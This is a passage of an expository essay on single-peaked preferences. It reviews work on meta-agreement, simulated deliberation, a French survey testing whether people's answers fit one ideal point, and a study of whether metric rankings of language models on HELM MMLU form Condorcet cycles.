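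Ottonelli and Porello (2012) reply in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that this requires much more agreement than it seems to. People must agree on which values matter, on the facts about every option, and on letting that one dimension decide their rankings. For example, two people might agree that a choice is about hair length, but one might still prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between.

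They also argue that to disagree along a single axis, people need two values and must accept that any step towards one is a step away from the other. If everyone wanted only the cleanest energy, everyone would rank the options the same way.

This can easily fail if we add an option to the energy example. Suppose oil is dirtier and more expensive than gas, but cleaner than coal and cheaper than wind. Someone who cares only about the environment ranks the four sources wind, gas, oil, coal. Someone who cares only about cost ranks them coal, gas, oil, wind. They agree on all the facts, but their rankings have no common axis because they follow the same pattern as Ana and Theo's.

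Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement may be even harder to reach than agreement on the ranking itself, and that it leaves little room for people with different values. Their argument is about how a group could become fully single-peaked through reasoning. It does not contradict the rise that List and colleagues measured, since a group can move from 52% to 80% without everyone meeting all these conditions. But it makes the meaning of that rise less clear, because participants' rankings can line up even if their reasons don't. List and colleagues acknowledge that some people may just adopt the ranking of politicians they trust. They think this can't fully explain the rise, because people who ended up better informed moved more.

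Discussion might also make group preferences less coherent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members change their preferences as they deliberate. Because they allowed ties, they looked at single-plateaued preferences, in which only favourites may tie. Deliberation usually brought groups closer to this condition. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to make coherent group preferences incoherent, whether or not the members reached meta-agreement. A simulation can't show how common such groups are. People in a deliberative poll have balanced briefing papers and a neutral moderator, so they may be less biased towards their own opinions than people who argue elsewhere.

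### One person's survey answers

Researchers can also test whether one person's answers fit a single ideal point. Any one ranking is single-peaked on some ordering of the options, but a numerical scale sets that order in advance, so the person's answers can fail the test.

Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, surveyed 469 people in France shortly after the June 2024 European Parliament election. They rated separately, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that policies should support disadvantaged groups and groups that contribute to the economy. They first answered freely, then 19 more times under different constraints, which usually kept them from giving their ideal answer to both questions.

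For example, if the two answers must add up to 10 and someone chooses 4 and 6, their ideal cannot be 7 and 5, because they could have chosen 5 and 5, which is closer to that ideal on both questions. Their ideal must be at least as high as their choice on both questions, or no higher on both. In other rounds the two answers had to rise together, which ruled out different regions. Each choice narrows down where the ideal could be, and the choices must also be consistent with one another.

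On average, one ideal point was consistent with 82% of a person's constrained answers, or between 15 and 16 of the 19 rounds. For at least half the respondents, the ideal points that best explained their choices covered less than 1% of all possible pairs of answers.

This is fairly good evidence that many respondents had something like a single ideal in mind, but preferences that aren't single-peaked can pass the test too. The test also doesn't show whether the remaining answers came from a second peak, carelessness or trouble with the sliders. Even if every respondent had passed perfectly, majority voting on both questions together could still produce cycles, because the options would vary in two dimensions rather than one.

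### Metrics that rank language models

The last test uses rankings produced by metrics instead of people's preferences. People often compare machine-learning models on several metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and each metric gives a ranking of the models from best to worst. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats these rankings as ballots and asks whether they are single-peaked. If they are, pairwise majority voting can combine them into one ranking without cycles, provided the number of metrics is odd and there are no ties.

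Their main data are the results of 23 language models on HELM MMLU, a benchmark with test questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the models produce Condorcet's cycle:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

When Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

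They then tried 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, or 3,486 combinations. In 1,426 combinations (41%), the metrics' rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This is compatible with the first result because the first search needed to find only one cycle per subject, while the second counted the combinations that were single-peaked in every subject.

Random rankings would almost never produce this result. Three random rankings of three models have a common axis 78% of the time, but the chance that 57 independent sets would all have one is less than one in a million. The subjects are not independent, though. A model that is slow on history questions is probably slow on law questions too, so a set of metrics that fits an axis in one subject is likely to fit one in many others. The 41% also depends on which models and metrics Gordienko and colleagues combined, since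 a common axis is easier to find with fewer models or fewer metrics.
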